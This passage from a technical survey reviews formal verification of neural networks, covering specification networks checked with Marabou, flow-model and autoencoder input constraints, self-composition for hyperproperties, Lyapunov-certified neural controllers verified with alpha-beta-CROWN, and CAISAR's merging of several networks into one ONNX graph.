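Marabou accepted only one network per query at the time, so Xie and colleagues extended its input language to support several networks and NESAL properties. Because Marabou numbers all variables in one sequence, they also added a record of which variables and constraints belong to which network. Finally, they extended its reports so that a counterexample can contain inputs to several networks. They did not need to change the solver's core substantially. Much of this work would be unnecessary today, because a query in Marabou 2.0 can encode several networks, and users can add constraints between them by hand through its Python interface, as Wu and colleagues describe.

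### Three properties and their violations

Xie and colleagues tested three properties, P1, P2 and P3. In all three, f is a classifier that outputs one score per class, 10 for digits and 43 for signs.

**P1: if the detector g reports class c, then f outputs c.** This is the stop-sign requirement with a classifier in place of the car's controller. The detector has two outputs, so "g reports c" is a single inequality. An input violates P1 if

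- g's score for "yes" is at least its score for "no", and
- at least one of f's other scores is as high as its score for c.

The "at least one" condition is an "or" of 9 inequalities for digits and 42 for signs. Signs need 42 because the classifier has 43 outputs and any class other than c can beat c, even though only ten sign classes served as c.

**P2: if the input is familiar and f outputs c, then f is confident.** The specification network is an *autoencoder*, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. After training on digits, it should rebuild digits well and other pictures badly. P2 counts a picture as familiar if no pixel of the rebuilt version differs from the original by more than ε. The confidence formula, in which m stands for the number of classes, simplifies to

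conf = (score of c) − (sum of all other scores)/m.

(The original notation leaves m open to interpretation. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, reuse the formula and explain that it means the number of outputs.) An input violates P2 if

- every pixel of g(x) lies within ε of the same pixel of x, and
- f's score for c is at least as high as each other score, and
- conf ≤ δ.

P2 consists of linear inequalities joined only by "and". For digits of 14×14 pixels, its three conditions come to 392 + 9 + 1 = 402 inequalities.

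Xie and colleagues describe P2 as requiring f to classify familiar inputs "correctly with high confidence", but the formula doesn't test correctness. P2 holds even if f classifies an ordinary 4 as a 9 with high confidence. Catching such errors would require adding a class detector like the one in P1 to the query, which NESAL allows. The formula also measures confidence in raw scores rather than probabilities, so multiplying all of f's scores by ten would multiply the confidence by ten without changing any classification.

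**P3** requires f and g, a second classifier, to compute the same scores to within ε. An input violates P3 if, for some class, f's score exceeds g's by more than ε or the reverse. The violation condition therefore has two inequalities per class, all joined by "or", for a total of 20 for digits and 86 for signs. P3 is much stricter than agreement on the chosen class. If f and g computed identical scores, adding 1 to all of g's scores would make every input violate P3 without changing the class g chooses.

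All three properties have the precondition "true", so as printed they don't limit pixel values to between 0 and 1. Anyone who reuses the properties should add those limits.

### Results on 2,200 tasks

| Property | Pixels | Hidden neurons in f | Hidden neurons in g | Alternatives in the violation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, digits | 28×28 | 3 layers of 10 | 3 layers of 10 | 9 | counterexamples, one timeout |
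| P2, digits | 14×14 | 1 layer of 10 | 1 layer of 10 | 1 | counterexamples |
| P3, digits | 28×28 | 3 layers of 20 | 3 layers of 20 | 20 | counterexamples |
| P1, signs | 16×16 | 3 layers of 12 | 3 layers of 5 | 42 | proved |
| P2, signs | 16×16 | 1 layer of 10 | 1 layer of 10 | 1 | counterexamples |
| P3, signs | 16×16 | 3 layers of 35 | 3 layers of 35 | 86 | counterexamples |

Each dataset had ten P1 tasks, one for each class c. It also had 200 P2 tasks, one for each combination of ten values of ε (0.05 to 0.14) and twenty values of δ (1 to 20), and ten P3 tasks, one for each ε. Xie and colleagues ran all of these five times, each time with newly trained networks, for a total of 5 × 2 × 220 = 2,200 tasks. Each task had a limit of 1,800 seconds on a slow dual-core processor with 8 GB of memory.

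On the digit classifiers, NSV timed out once, on P1, and found a counterexample in all other cases. On the traffic-sign classifiers, it proved P1 and refuted P2 and P3 in every case.

The total of 2,200 tasks makes the evidence look broader than it is. P2 accounts for 2,000 of them, and its settings are nested. More pictures count as familiar as ε rises, and more count as unconfident as δ rises. For the same pair of networks and the same class, an input that violates P2 at ε = 0.05 and δ = 1 therefore violates it at all the other settings. P3 is nested the other way, so an input that violates it at ε = 0.14 violates it at every other setting. The refutations of P3 are also unsurprising, because nobody had trained the two networks to produce equal scores, and the property fails if they differ by more than 0.14 on a single output anywhere in the input space.

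That leaves the 50 sign tasks for P1 as the only proofs. In the conference version of the paper, Xie and colleagues say they believe these hold only because the detector failed to recognise its class at such low resolution. The extended version mentions only the low resolution. If they are right, the results on real data show that NSV can find violations, but not that it can prove anything substantial about a classifier.

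Finding a violation is also easier than proving that none exists, because a solver can stop at the first bad input, whereas a proof has to exclude all of them. For this reason Abu Zaid and colleagues measured running times only on properties that hold. Their queries joined an image model for 10×10-pixel images to a classifier with up to 15 layers. Marabou and ERAN, a tool based on bound propagation, both finished within seconds, and their running times were roughly proportional to the number of layers. On a larger set of inputs, however, Marabou reached its 200-second limit, while ERAN needed 20 milliseconds. P1 covers all pictures, which is the largest possible set.

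### How far the sizes carry

Xie and colleagues state that they wanted to show that existing solvers can handle specification networks and that the counterexamples become more useful, not to measure speed or scaling. Their networks are big enough for the first aim, but the largest query, P3 on signs, contains only 210 ReLUs, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network. The sign pictures are 16×16 pixels with no colour, which gives 256 inputs, one per pixel. A full-HD colour picture from a car's camera has about 6.2 million numbers, nearly 8,000 times as many as the largest input here.

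*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) groups NSV with other methods that rely on constraint solvers and argues that none of them can scale to high-dimensional inputs and large networks, using Marabou's measured performance as evidence. This is a fair criticism of the 2022 tool, but a weaker one of specification networks, because the idea doesn't depend on a particular solver.

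Solvers have also improved since. Marabou came second in the 2023 competition, but *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) doesn't include it among the seven tools ranked for 2025. α,β-CROWN won again that year, in a contest that included classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain colour photographs with far more varied content than MNIST. A competition task consists of one network and one property, and the organisers' example of a property is robustness around a single image. P1 has two networks and no image to start from, so it is hard to tell how much of this progress would carry over to it.

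Neider, one of the method's three inventors, now assigns it a narrower role. He co-wrote *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for vehicles and drones that use very large models. He and his colleagues cite specification networks as one way to state properties at the boundary between a perception network and the conventional software that uses its output. They expect direct verification of the large models themselves to run into severe problems of scale and specification. They would rather verify small components and interfaces, and have a simple, proven controller take over when a monitor detects trouble.

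### Counterexamples with and without the autoencoder

The second aim of the experiments was better counterexamples. To test it, Xie and colleagues removed the autoencoder from P2, leaving

if f outputs c, then conf > δ,

and ran the unmodified Marabou on the digit classifiers. The counterexamples were mostly random noise, and not one of them looked close to the digits in the dataset. With the autoencoder in the query, the two counterexamples they print look like digits.

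This is to be expected, because a 14×14 picture has 196 free pixels, nearly all combinations of which look like static, and nothing makes a solver favor the rare ones that look like handwriting. The autoencoder adds 392 inequalities that exclude most of the static. A smudged 7 that the classifier misclassifies is more informative to an engineer than a noise picture, which only shows that the classifier behaves oddly on noise.

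The evidence is thin because it consists of a few selected pictures judged by eye, with no count of how many counterexamples from either query resemble digits. Abu Zaid and colleagues repeated the comparison on 10×10 digit images, replacing the autoencoder with a different kind of image model. They again got noise without the model and pictures resembling a 7 and an 8 with it.

A more serious doubt is whether an autoencoder can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones at all. Xie and colleagues rely on a 2014 study by Sakurada and Yairi for the idea that a large reconstruction error indicates unusual data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that a small error doesn't prove the data is familiar. They prove this for autoencoders without activation functions. Once fully trained, such a network perfectly reconstructs every point on a particular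 flat surface that passes through the data and extends to infinity, so some points arbitrarily far from the training data have zero error.

They also give an example with a ReLU, in which all normal data lie on a diagonal line. With numbers added, it fits the two-input setting of the previous section. Suppose all training points have x1 = x2, with values between 0.4 and 0.6. The autoencoder computes

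h = ReLU(x1 + x2)

and returns h/2 for both coordinates. It rebuilds the training points perfectly, but it does the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). For any other point in the unit square, both coordinates are off by half the difference between x1 and x2. With ε = 0.05, the test therefore accepts the whole diagonal strip in which x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.1, although the data cover only the middle fifth of the diagonal. If the checked network fails only near (1, 1), the solver returns a point from there as a "familiar" counterexample.

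Bounding the pixel values keeps the solver from choosing arbitrarily large inputs, but the problem remains. In experiments, Bouman and Heskes found that trained autoencoders also reconstruct points in the empty space between clusters of data. For digits, these could be blends of two numerals that nobody would write. Bouman and Heskes warn that an attacker could search for such regions deliberately. A solver does the same kind of search, since it considers every input that passes the test, however rare in practice. A good average score on test data therefore gives little assurance. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark framework for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, also warns against reading the reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal.

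The opposite mistake, where the autoencoder rebuilds a real digit badly, is harder to notice. That digit then counts as unfamiliar, and f may do anything on it without violating P2. This is likely in the experiments because ten hidden neurons have to reproduce 196 pixels, and a single pixel that is off by more than ε disqualifies the picture. Xie and colleagues don't report how many real digits pass, and a proof of P2 would be hard to interpret without that count. Anyone can get it by running the autoencoder on the 10,000 MNIST test images. A larger ε would let in more real digits but also more junk images.

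### Flow models instead of autoencoders

VeriFlow, which Neider also helped develop, is the most direct continuation of the 2022 work. It replaces the autoencoder with a *flow model*, a network F that turns random numbers z into pictures. F can also run backwards, so each picture x comes from exactly one z. The z's follow a simple, known distribution. The solver searches over the likely z's, which F turns into pictures for the classifier, instead of searching over pixels and then checking whether the picture is familiar.

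To make this work, Abu Zaid and colleagues build F so that it stretches space by the same factor everywhere. The probability density at a picture x is then the density at its z divided by a constant, so the most likely pictures come from exactly the most likely z's. In the simplest case the density at z depends only on the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates and falls as that sum grows. The likely pictures are then those with

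|z1| + |z2| + ... + |zn| ≤ r.

A solver can take this as linear constraints, with one extra variable for each absolute value. F uses only ReLUs and linear steps, so Marabou can handle the complete query. The number r also has a clear meaning that ε lacks, because the engineer can choose it so that the region contains, say, 90% of the learned distribution. If the model fits the data imperfectly, the engineer can adjust r until the region contains 90% of a held-out set of real pictures, which provides the count that P2 lacks.

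The flow model still has to learn what digits look like, and it can get that wrong. In the 2026 version of *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid and colleagues tested their models statistically on MNIST. The sums of absolute values matched the theory almost perfectly, so the likely region contains about as many real digits as it should. But the z's of real digits weren't spread evenly over all directions, and some directions had none. They conclude that the region covers the likely digits well but probably also includes some unfamiliar pictures. The objection to autoencoders therefore applies here too, though the tests reveal the problem before anyone starts a proof.

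They then used the generative model F to check robustness for many pictures at once. The property is that if a picture x generated by F and another picture x' differ by at most ε, the classifier assigns both to the same class. The query contains F and two copies of the classifier, one applied to x and the other to x'. The pictures were of the digit 0 at the full 28×28 pixels, and the classifier was a two-layer network with 91% accuracy. With ε = 0.001, Marabou 2 proved the property in 3.7 seconds. In the same time, it could check robustness for about 170 pictures one by one.

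α,β-CROWN could check single pictures but didn't support the combined property. Marabou did, though with what Abu Zaid and colleagues call "erratic behavior" when a query includes several networks. They therefore gave up the intended set of likely inputs and used a small box inside it. The box contains less than 1% of the set, so the proof in 3.7 seconds covers less than a hundredth of the inputs it was meant to cover.

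## Properties built as extra layers and checked by bound propagation

VeriFlow's robustness query has a generator in front of the classifier and two copies of the classifier side by side. Boetius and Leue give a general construction for queries of this shape. They add layers before and after the checked network so that the whole property becomes one computational graph, which takes inputs from a box and outputs a single number. A bound-propagation tool can then treat this graph like any other network.

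### Input network, copies and satisfaction network

Some properties can't be judged from one run of a network. Suppose a network computes a permitted speed from the amount of rain, and the speed must not rise as the rain gets heavier. Finding a violation requires comparing the outputs for two different amounts of rain. Computer scientists call such properties *hyperproperties*. The usual way to check them is *self-composition*, in which the engineer places several copies of the same network side by side and states the property over all their inputs and outputs.

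The construction has three parts:

- an *input network* turns each point w of a box W into v inputs for the checked network;
- v copies of the checked network, all with the same weights, process one input each;
- a *satisfaction network* takes all v inputs and all v outputs and returns a number that is non-negative exactly when the property holds for them.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, the checked network has the property if and only if the output of the combined graph is non-negative for every w in W. This follows directly from the definitions, because the input network produces exactly the admissible combinations of inputs, and the sign of the output shows whether the property holds for each one. The condition on all admissible combinations thus becomes a condition on all points of a box, which verifiers accept.

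The satisfaction network needs the inputs as well as the outputs because some properties compare the two. For example, a property may require the distance between two outputs to be at most K times the distance between their inputs. Its satisfaction function is K times the input distance minus the output distance. For robustness, the input network takes a point x and a small shift, and returns both x and the shifted point clipped to the allowed range. For a fairness property, it returns one version of the same person for each value of a sensitive attribute.

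### Formulas as maxima and minima

The two-input example needed one maximum for one implication. For a longer formula, Boetius and Leue first rewrite it as an "or" of "and"s over linear inequalities. An "and" holds when the smallest of its terms is non-negative, and an "or" holds when the largest is. So

(A ≥ 0 and B ≥ 0) or (C ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0)

is the same as

max(min(A, B), min(C, D)) ≥ 0.

Every formula built from "and" and "or" can be rewritten as an "or" of "and"s, but the result may be very long. Twenty two-way "or"s joined by "and" expand into 2^20 "and"s, about a million. An engineer can avoid this expansion by nesting the minima and maxima in the same way as the original formula's "and"s and "or"s, which here gives a minimum of twenty maxima.

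The ReLU formula for the maximum, max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, also yields the minimum and the absolute value:

- min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b) = b − ReLU(b − a);
- |a| = max(a, −a) = ReLU(2a) − a.

For the property "both copies choose the same class", with ten classes, the satisfaction function takes the minimum of 18 score differences for each class, nine from each copy, and then the maximum of those minimums over the ten classes. This replaces the 90 pairs of different classes that violate the property. The printed formula also compares each class with itself. That difference is always 0, so the function can never be positive and a proof can never have a margin. Leaving out this comparison avoids the problem without changing the property.

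### Monotonicity, from the box to the bound

In the rain example, the box contains two numbers a and b between 0 and 1. The input network sorts them:

x1 = min(a, b) and x2 = max(a, b).

If f is the checked network and x2 is the input with more rain, the satisfaction function is s = f(x1) − f(x2), which is non-negative exactly when the speed for x2 is no higher than the speed for x1.

Real networks have other inputs besides rain, such as the time of day. As printed, the monotonicity example in Boetius and Leue lets these differ freely between the two copies, so it requires much more than monotonicity. When both copies have the same rain value, the condition applies in both directions, so their outputs must be equal whatever the other inputs are, which means the output can depend only on the rain. Ordinary monotonicity requires both copies to share the other inputs, so for a network with n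 inputs, the box has n + 1 dimensions instead of 2n.

The tool that Boetius and Leue recommend for such graphs is α,β-CROWN. It computes its bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, whose method Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain step by step. The library looks for a linear expression in the inputs that the output never falls below. It works backwards through the graph:

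1. Give the output node the coefficient 1.
2. Replace each operation by a linear expression in its own inputs. If the operation's coefficient is positive, the expression must never exceed the true value. If the coefficient is negative, it must never fall below it.
3. Where several paths lead back to the same node, add their coefficients before continuing.
4. At the inputs, take the lower end of the range for a positive coefficient and the upper end for a negative one.

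Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x − 0.5) as the checked network. Then

s = ReLU(x2 − 0.5) − ReLU(x1 − 0.5).

The first ReLU has a positive coefficient and needs a line below it. Any slope between 0 and 1 is allowed, and a slope of one half gives 0.5·x2 − 0.25. The second has a negative coefficient and needs a line above it, which is the upper edge of the familiar triangle, 0.5·x1. Together they give

s ≥ 0.5·x2 − 0.5·x1 − 0.25.

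The maximum of a and b is at least their average, and the minimum is at most their average. The coefficient of a is therefore 0.25 along the path through x2 and −0.25 along the path through x1. These cancel, as do the coefficients of b, so s ≥ −0.25, whereas plain intervals give only s ≥ −0.5.

Splitting once, on the ReLU of x1, finishes the proof. If this ReLU is inactive, s equals the other ReLU's output, which can't be negative. If it is active, x2 is also at least 0.5, so s = x2 − x1 ≥ 0.

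No network can satisfy monotonicity with a margin, because s is 0 whenever a = b. Li and colleagues describe the tool's standard task as proving that a function is strictly positive, so a monotonicity query needs a small tolerance, such as s > −0.000001. The proof then allows the speed to rise by up to that tolerance.

The backward method works for any operation that has linear lower and upper bounds. α,β-CROWN has these bounds for sines, products, divisions, square roots and softmax, among others. The bounds for a ReLU depend on the range of its input, which the library finds by running the same procedure on the part of the graph that leads up to the ReLU. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training.

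### Where a trained detector enters the graph

The auxiliary networks in Boetius and Leue are constructed by hand and exact. The sorting layers put every pair in the right order, and nobody has to measure how often they fail. A trained detector has an error rate, but the construction has room for it. The satisfaction network already receives the checked network's inputs, so the detector g can sit inside it and read them there. The stop-sign property then needs only one copy of f and an input network that passes the picture through unchanged. The satisfaction function is the larger of two numbers:

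- g's score for "no" minus its score for "yes";
- f's score for "decelerate" minus the highest of its other scores.

An image generator such as VeriFlow's would go into the input network instead. Theorem 1 still holds in both cases, but it is then a statement about what the trained networks compute.

Boetius and Leue report no experiments. Their construction multiplies the number of ReLUs by the number of copies, and they point to specialised encodings that interleave the copies to get tighter bounds.

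### Two copies and a confidence threshold

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, tested self-composition with two copies. They used Marabou and left the property as constraints outside the networks. Their starting point is a defect in the obvious definition of global robustness, by which any two inputs closer than some distance must get the same class. One can walk from any input to any other in steps shorter than that distance, so only a classifier that gives every input the same class can pass. They therefore require agreement only where the network is confident:

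if x and x' are close and the confidence at x is above κ, then x and x' get the same class.

Marabou checks this with a separate query for each class i. In each query, it searches for two close inputs such that the first copy of the network predicts i with confidence above κ and the second copy does not predict i. For fairness, two inputs are close if they describe people who differ in the sensitive attribute and hardly at all in the others.

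The confidence is the highest softmax probability, which Marabou couldn't express. Let d be the winning score minus the next highest, n the number of classes, and σ the S-shaped sigmoid function. Then the confidence lies between σ(d − ln(n − 1)) and σ(d). (The paper prints a plus sign before the logarithm, which would put the lower limit above the upper one.) Athavale and colleagues replace σ by 35 straight segments. The gap between the two limits is at most

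(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)².

The value is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. It would be 0.5 for the ten digits, and the method is restricted to networks with two to five outputs.

A simpler query could replace the confidence condition with d > ln(κ/(1 − κ)). This would also be sound, because the confidence is at most σ(d), so every input with confidence above κ satisfies the inequality. For two classes, as in three of the four networks in the experiments, this is the exact linear threshold already described. With more classes, it is still a list of linear inequalities.

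Those networks have up to 50 neurons each and predict credit risk (German Credit), income (Adult), bar exam results (Law School) and reoffending (COMPAS). Athavale and colleagues proved the last three robust for confidence above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less. The credit network had counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7, but they proved it robust above 0.75, even for large differences between the inputs.

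In the fairness checks, the credit network passed for both gender and age at a threshold of 0.5, in about 11 seconds each. The COMPAS network failed for ethnicity at 0.5 and at 0.99, and Marabou found each counterexample within 26 seconds. The network passed at 0.999, but the proof took almost three hours. When Athavale and colleagues ran the network on a counterexample, its true confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, but the approximated softmax leaves the range between undecided.

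Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network that is never confident satisfies the definition, because there are then no pairs to compare. A network that gives everybody the same answer also satisfies it. Their networks' accuracies, between 0.71 and 0.94, don't rule out that the networks give nearly everybody the same answer, if most people in the data have the same label.

### A learned certificate of stability

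Control engineering provides larger tests, in which the property itself contains a trained function. The checked network is a controller that steers a physical system towards a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright or a drone hovering in place. The system must reach the goal from every state in some region. This requirement covers infinitely many future steps, so a query can't encode it directly.

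A *Lyapunov function* V reduces it to a single step. V works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and it shrinks with every step the system takes. If such a function exists, the system must settle at the goal. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train the controller and V together. They then verify this property for every state x in a box B:

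if V(x) < ρ, then V(x') ≤ q·V(x) and x' is in B.

Here x' is the state one time step later, q is a constant below 1, and ρ is the level that marks the edge of the certified region.

V is a specification network because it stands for the condition "from here, the system will reach the goal". Unlike a badly trained stop-sign detector, a badly trained V can't produce a false proof. Any V that is zero only at the goal and passes the check proves convergence, however it was obtained. A bad V either fails the check or makes the region useless. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, point out that V could be large almost everywhere. Hardly any state would then satisfy V(x) < ρ, and the implication would hold because it applied to almost no states. They add a term to the training objective that rewards a larger region.

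The first condition, that V is zero only at the goal, needs no verification because Yang and colleagues build it into the formula:

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁.

Here φ is an ordinary network, x* is the goal, R is a learned matrix, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The last term is a sum of absolute values and is positive everywhere except at the goal. The proof relies on the equations that describe how the system moves being accurate. If the real drone is heavier than the one in the equations, the proof doesn't apply to it.

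The whole property forms one graph. The state x goes into the controller, and the controller's command and x go into the equations of motion, which give x'. The specification network V is applied to both x and x', so here it is the one that needs two copies.

Yang and colleagues also treat systems in which the controller can't measure the state directly. One is a drone that moves in a vertical plane and measures six distances with a lidar. An additional network, the *observer*, estimates the state from these readings. The networks in the query share one input, the true state together with the estimation error. The controller receives the sum of the two, which is the estimated state, and the lidar distances computed from the true state. V receives the true state and the error. The conversions from the shared input to each network's inputs are ordinary nodes in the graph, including a division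 by a cosine and a cut-off at the sensor's range.

### The implication as a disjunction over a box

α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets, and the region where V(x) < ρ is not a box. Earlier methods required V to shrink everywhere in B, then took the largest level set of V that fitted inside. This fails when V grows at some state outside the region, where nobody needs it to shrink. It can also waste much of the box. In an example by Yang and colleagues, the state has two coordinates and both shrink by a tenth at each step. B is the square from −1 to 1, and V is the sum of the squared coordinates. Every state in the square reaches the goal, but the earlier method certifies only the circle inside it, which is 79% of the area.

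Yang and colleagues move the level into the property and verify, for every x in B:

(V(x') ≤ q·V(x) and x' is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

To process this, α,β-CROWN needs an "and" of "or"s, the reverse of the order that Boetius and Leue use. With n state variables, "x' is in B" consists of 2n inequalities, so there are 2n + 1 clauses, each ending in "or V(x) ≥ ρ". For six state variables, that makes 13. The clause about shrinking becomes a vector with two entries:

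(q·V(x) − V(x'), V(x) − ρ).

According to Li and colleagues' 2026 tutorial, a clause passes on a box once at least one entry has a positive lower bound. This test is stricter than necessary, because in a box that straddles the level ρ, each entry may be negative somewhere even though the entries are never all negative at the same state. The tool then has to split the box and try again.

For training, Yang and colleagues also need the property as a single number whose gradient they can follow. With the sign turned round to match the convention used so far, it is

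max(−ReLU(V(x') − q·V(x)) − c·H(x'), V(x) − ρ),

where H adds up how far x' lies outside B and c is a positive constant. This is a satisfaction function in the sense of Boetius and Leue, with a learned V inside it.

The tool first tries to find a counterexample by following gradients. If that fails, it computes bounds once for the whole box, and if these are too loose, it starts branch and bound. It splits the inputs rather than the ReLUs and can process tens of thousands of boxes at a time on a graphics processor. A common rule is to multiply each input's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of that input's range, then split the input with the largest product.

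At the goal, V(x) and V(x') are both zero, so there is no margin and cutting does not help. The tutorial's example allows a tolerance of one millionth. Another remedy is to exclude a small area around the goal from the proof.

### Systems, sizes and running times

The table gives the sizes and verification times of the networks that Yang and colleagues trained, and the verification times that Shi and colleagues later achieved with networks of nearly the same design.

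| System | State variables in the query | Hidden neurons | Form of V | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | controller 32, V 40 | network | 33 s | 1.8 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | controller 32, V 40 | network | 39 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | controller 24, observer 16 | quadratic | 94 s | 5.3 s |
| Drone | 6 | controller 16 | quadratic | 1.1 h | 49 s |
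| Drone with lidar | 8 | controller 16, observer 16 | quadratic | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |

The drone's controller is half the size of the pendulum's, yet its proof took more than a hundred times as long. The number of inputs affects proof time most here, because the tool splits the input ranges into boxes. Shi and colleagues count about 60,000 boxes for the vehicle, 154 million for the drone and 2.7 billion for the drone with lidar.

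In the three larger systems, V is a quadratic formula with a learned matrix and no hidden neurons. The results for a V with hidden neurons therefore come from systems with two state variables.

Shi and colleagues got their shorter times by changing the training. Yang and colleagues train on individual counterexamples, which removes violations but doesn't make the networks easy to bound. Shi and colleagues divide B into small boxes and train the networks to improve the computed bounds on them, splitting the difficult boxes further as training proceeds. They then give these boxes to the verifier as a starting point. Without these boxes, the verifier had not finished verifying the drone with lidar after 12 hours. Their training takes longer than the older method's. Training and verification together took 1.5 hours instead of 1.2 for the drone without lidar, but 2.8 hours instead of 9 for the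 drone with lidar.

Their certified regions are also 16 times larger for the drone and 164 times larger for the drone with lidar. They still fill only about 1% and 0.1% of the volume of the box B, respectively. In eight dimensions, 0.1% is larger than it sounds, because a box with sides 42% as long as B's fills the same share.

Yang and colleagues also compared their verifier, α,β-CROWN, with DITL, an earlier MILP-based method, using DITL's own trained networks. DITL was faster on the pendulum, taking 7.8 seconds against 11.3. α,β-CROWN was faster on a pole balanced on a cart (129 seconds against 448) and on a model of a vertical take-off aircraft with six state variables (217 seconds against 1,935).

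The aircraft proof in DITL covered the wrong set. It was meant to leave out only a tiny box around the goal, in which all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value. Instead, the code left out every state in which *any* of the six was below 0.1, which is about 47% of the whole region. After the code was corrected, training no longer succeeded. The solver's output could not have revealed the mistake, because the solver correctly checked the query it was given.

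### Continuous time and higher dimensions

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, extend the method to systems that move continuously instead of in steps. There is no next state to compare with, so the property concerns the rate at which V changes along the system's motion:

if c1 ≤ V(x) ≤ c2, then V is decreasing at x.

A second condition keeps the system from leaving through the sides of the box. Together, the two conditions prove that every path starting with V(x) ≤ c2 reaches the smaller region V(x) ≤ c1 and stays there. The smaller region contains the goal, where V cannot strictly decrease.

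The rate of change of V is its gradient multiplied by the system's velocity. α,β-CROWN computes the gradient by adding nodes for the chain rule to the graph, then bounds the extended graph like any other. The levels c1 and c2 need not be fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues search for the best ρ by repeating the entire verification at different values, while Li and colleagues adjust the levels during a single run. When the tool finds a counterexample near the edge of the band, it narrows the band to exclude it, and all the boxes it has already proved remain valid.

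In tests, α,β-CROWN was faster than dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic that earlier work on continuous systems had relied on. In six settings with two state variables, α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds each, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. For the pole on a cart, which has four state variables, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer.

The full proof was infeasible for the drone, which has six state variables. Li and colleagues verified only a thin band, with V(x) between 0.2 and 0.20001, which took 58 hours. This result proves that the drone never leaves the region V(x) ≤ 0.2, but not that it approaches the goal. The main obstacle is multiplying the gradient by the velocity, because straight lines approximate products poorly.

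For the drone's full band and for two other systems of the same size, they relied on a gradient search that found no counterexample. For a drone with 12 state variables, longer searches still found violations after training, and the remaining evidence is more than a million simulated flights that all reached the goal. The paper's largest improvement, a region about 150,000 times the size of the best earlier one for the six-variable drone, is supported only by the gradient search.

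## Merging networks and preprocessing into one file: CAISAR

Engineers who use α,β-CROWN this way have to program the combined graph themselves. CAISAR, an open-source platform from the French research institute CEA List, builds the graph automatically from a written property. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and reports tests with several verifiers.

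CAISAR users write properties in WhyML, the language of Why3, a platform for proving ordinary programs correct. A property may refer to several networks, feed the output of one into another, and include arithmetic on inputs and outputs. CAISAR can pass properties to nine verification tools, but most of them expect one network with one input. CAISAR therefore writes a new ONNX file that contains all the networks and the arithmetic between them, together with a property that refers only to the new file's inputs and outputs.

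Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues already wanted to verify pipelines in which one model's output is another's input in *CAISAR* (2022). According to the release history in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025), version 2.0 added the merging of several networks into one file in June 2024, and this works "within particular patterns".

### From an expression to a graph

Alberti and colleagues explain the method with the expression

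nn2(nn1(x1), x1 + ε) + nn1(x0).

Here nn1 takes one number and nn2 takes two. The variables x0, x1 and ε each have a range that the property sets. Suppose the requirement is that the expression never exceeds 2. The new graph then has these parts:

1. The Input node holds all the variables as one vector, (x0, x1, ε).
2. Three Gather nodes each pick one entry out of that vector.
3. A copy of nn1 reads the Gather node for x1.
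4. An Add node computes x1 + ε.
5. A Concat node joins the results of steps 3 and 4 into a vector with two entries.
6. A copy of nn2 reads this vector.
7. A second copy of nn1 reads the Gather node for x0.
8. A last Add node sums the results of steps 6 and 7. Its output is y, the output of the new file.

The requirement is now y ≤ 2 for every (x0, x1, ε) in a box, which is an ordinary query about one network.

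Steps 3, 6 and 7 all use the same substitution rule. The notation nn1[Input ← nn2] stands for the graph of nn1 without its Input node, in which every arrow that used to start there starts at the output of nn2 instead. The result computes nn1(nn2(x)), so the network inside the brackets runs first. Any other node can take the place of nn2, provided that it delivers as many numbers as nn1 reads. With T(a) for the node that computes the expression a, the whole translation fits into four rules:

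- T(xi) = Gather(Input, i);
- T(a + b) = Add(T(a), T(b));
- T((a, b)) = Concat(T(a), T(b));
- T(nn(a)) = nn[Input ← T(a)].

The translation leaves comparisons outside the file. For a controller f and a detector g, a final Concat node would combine their outputs as y0 and y1, and the property would be "if y1 ≥ 0.2, then y0 ≥ 0.2". Boetius and Leue would turn this implication into extra layers as well. CAISAR instead splits the formula into several queries when a tool such as Marabou can't handle an "or", then combines the answers.

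The example needs two copies of nn1 because each takes a different input, so all of nn1's ReLUs appear twice. If nn1(x1) occurred twice in an expression, one copy would be enough. A code change by Bobot (2024), *[NN_prover] Can convert to ONNX output terms*, makes CAISAR store each translated expression and reuse it. This keeps the file small and helps bound propagation, because coefficients can cancel only at a shared node. If nn1(x1) − nn1(x1) used two separate copies, every unsettled ReLU would get a lower line in one copy and an upper line in the other, and the bounds on the difference would no longer be exactly zero.

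Verifiers differ in the ONNX operations they accept, so CAISAR can replace some operations with others. It can replace a Gather node with a multiplication by a column that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which picks out the same entry. It can also replace division by a constant with multiplication by the constant's reciprocal, though rounding can then change the last digit of the result. In an early version of the code, the function that writes the merged file stopped with an error at convolution layers, which most image networks contain.

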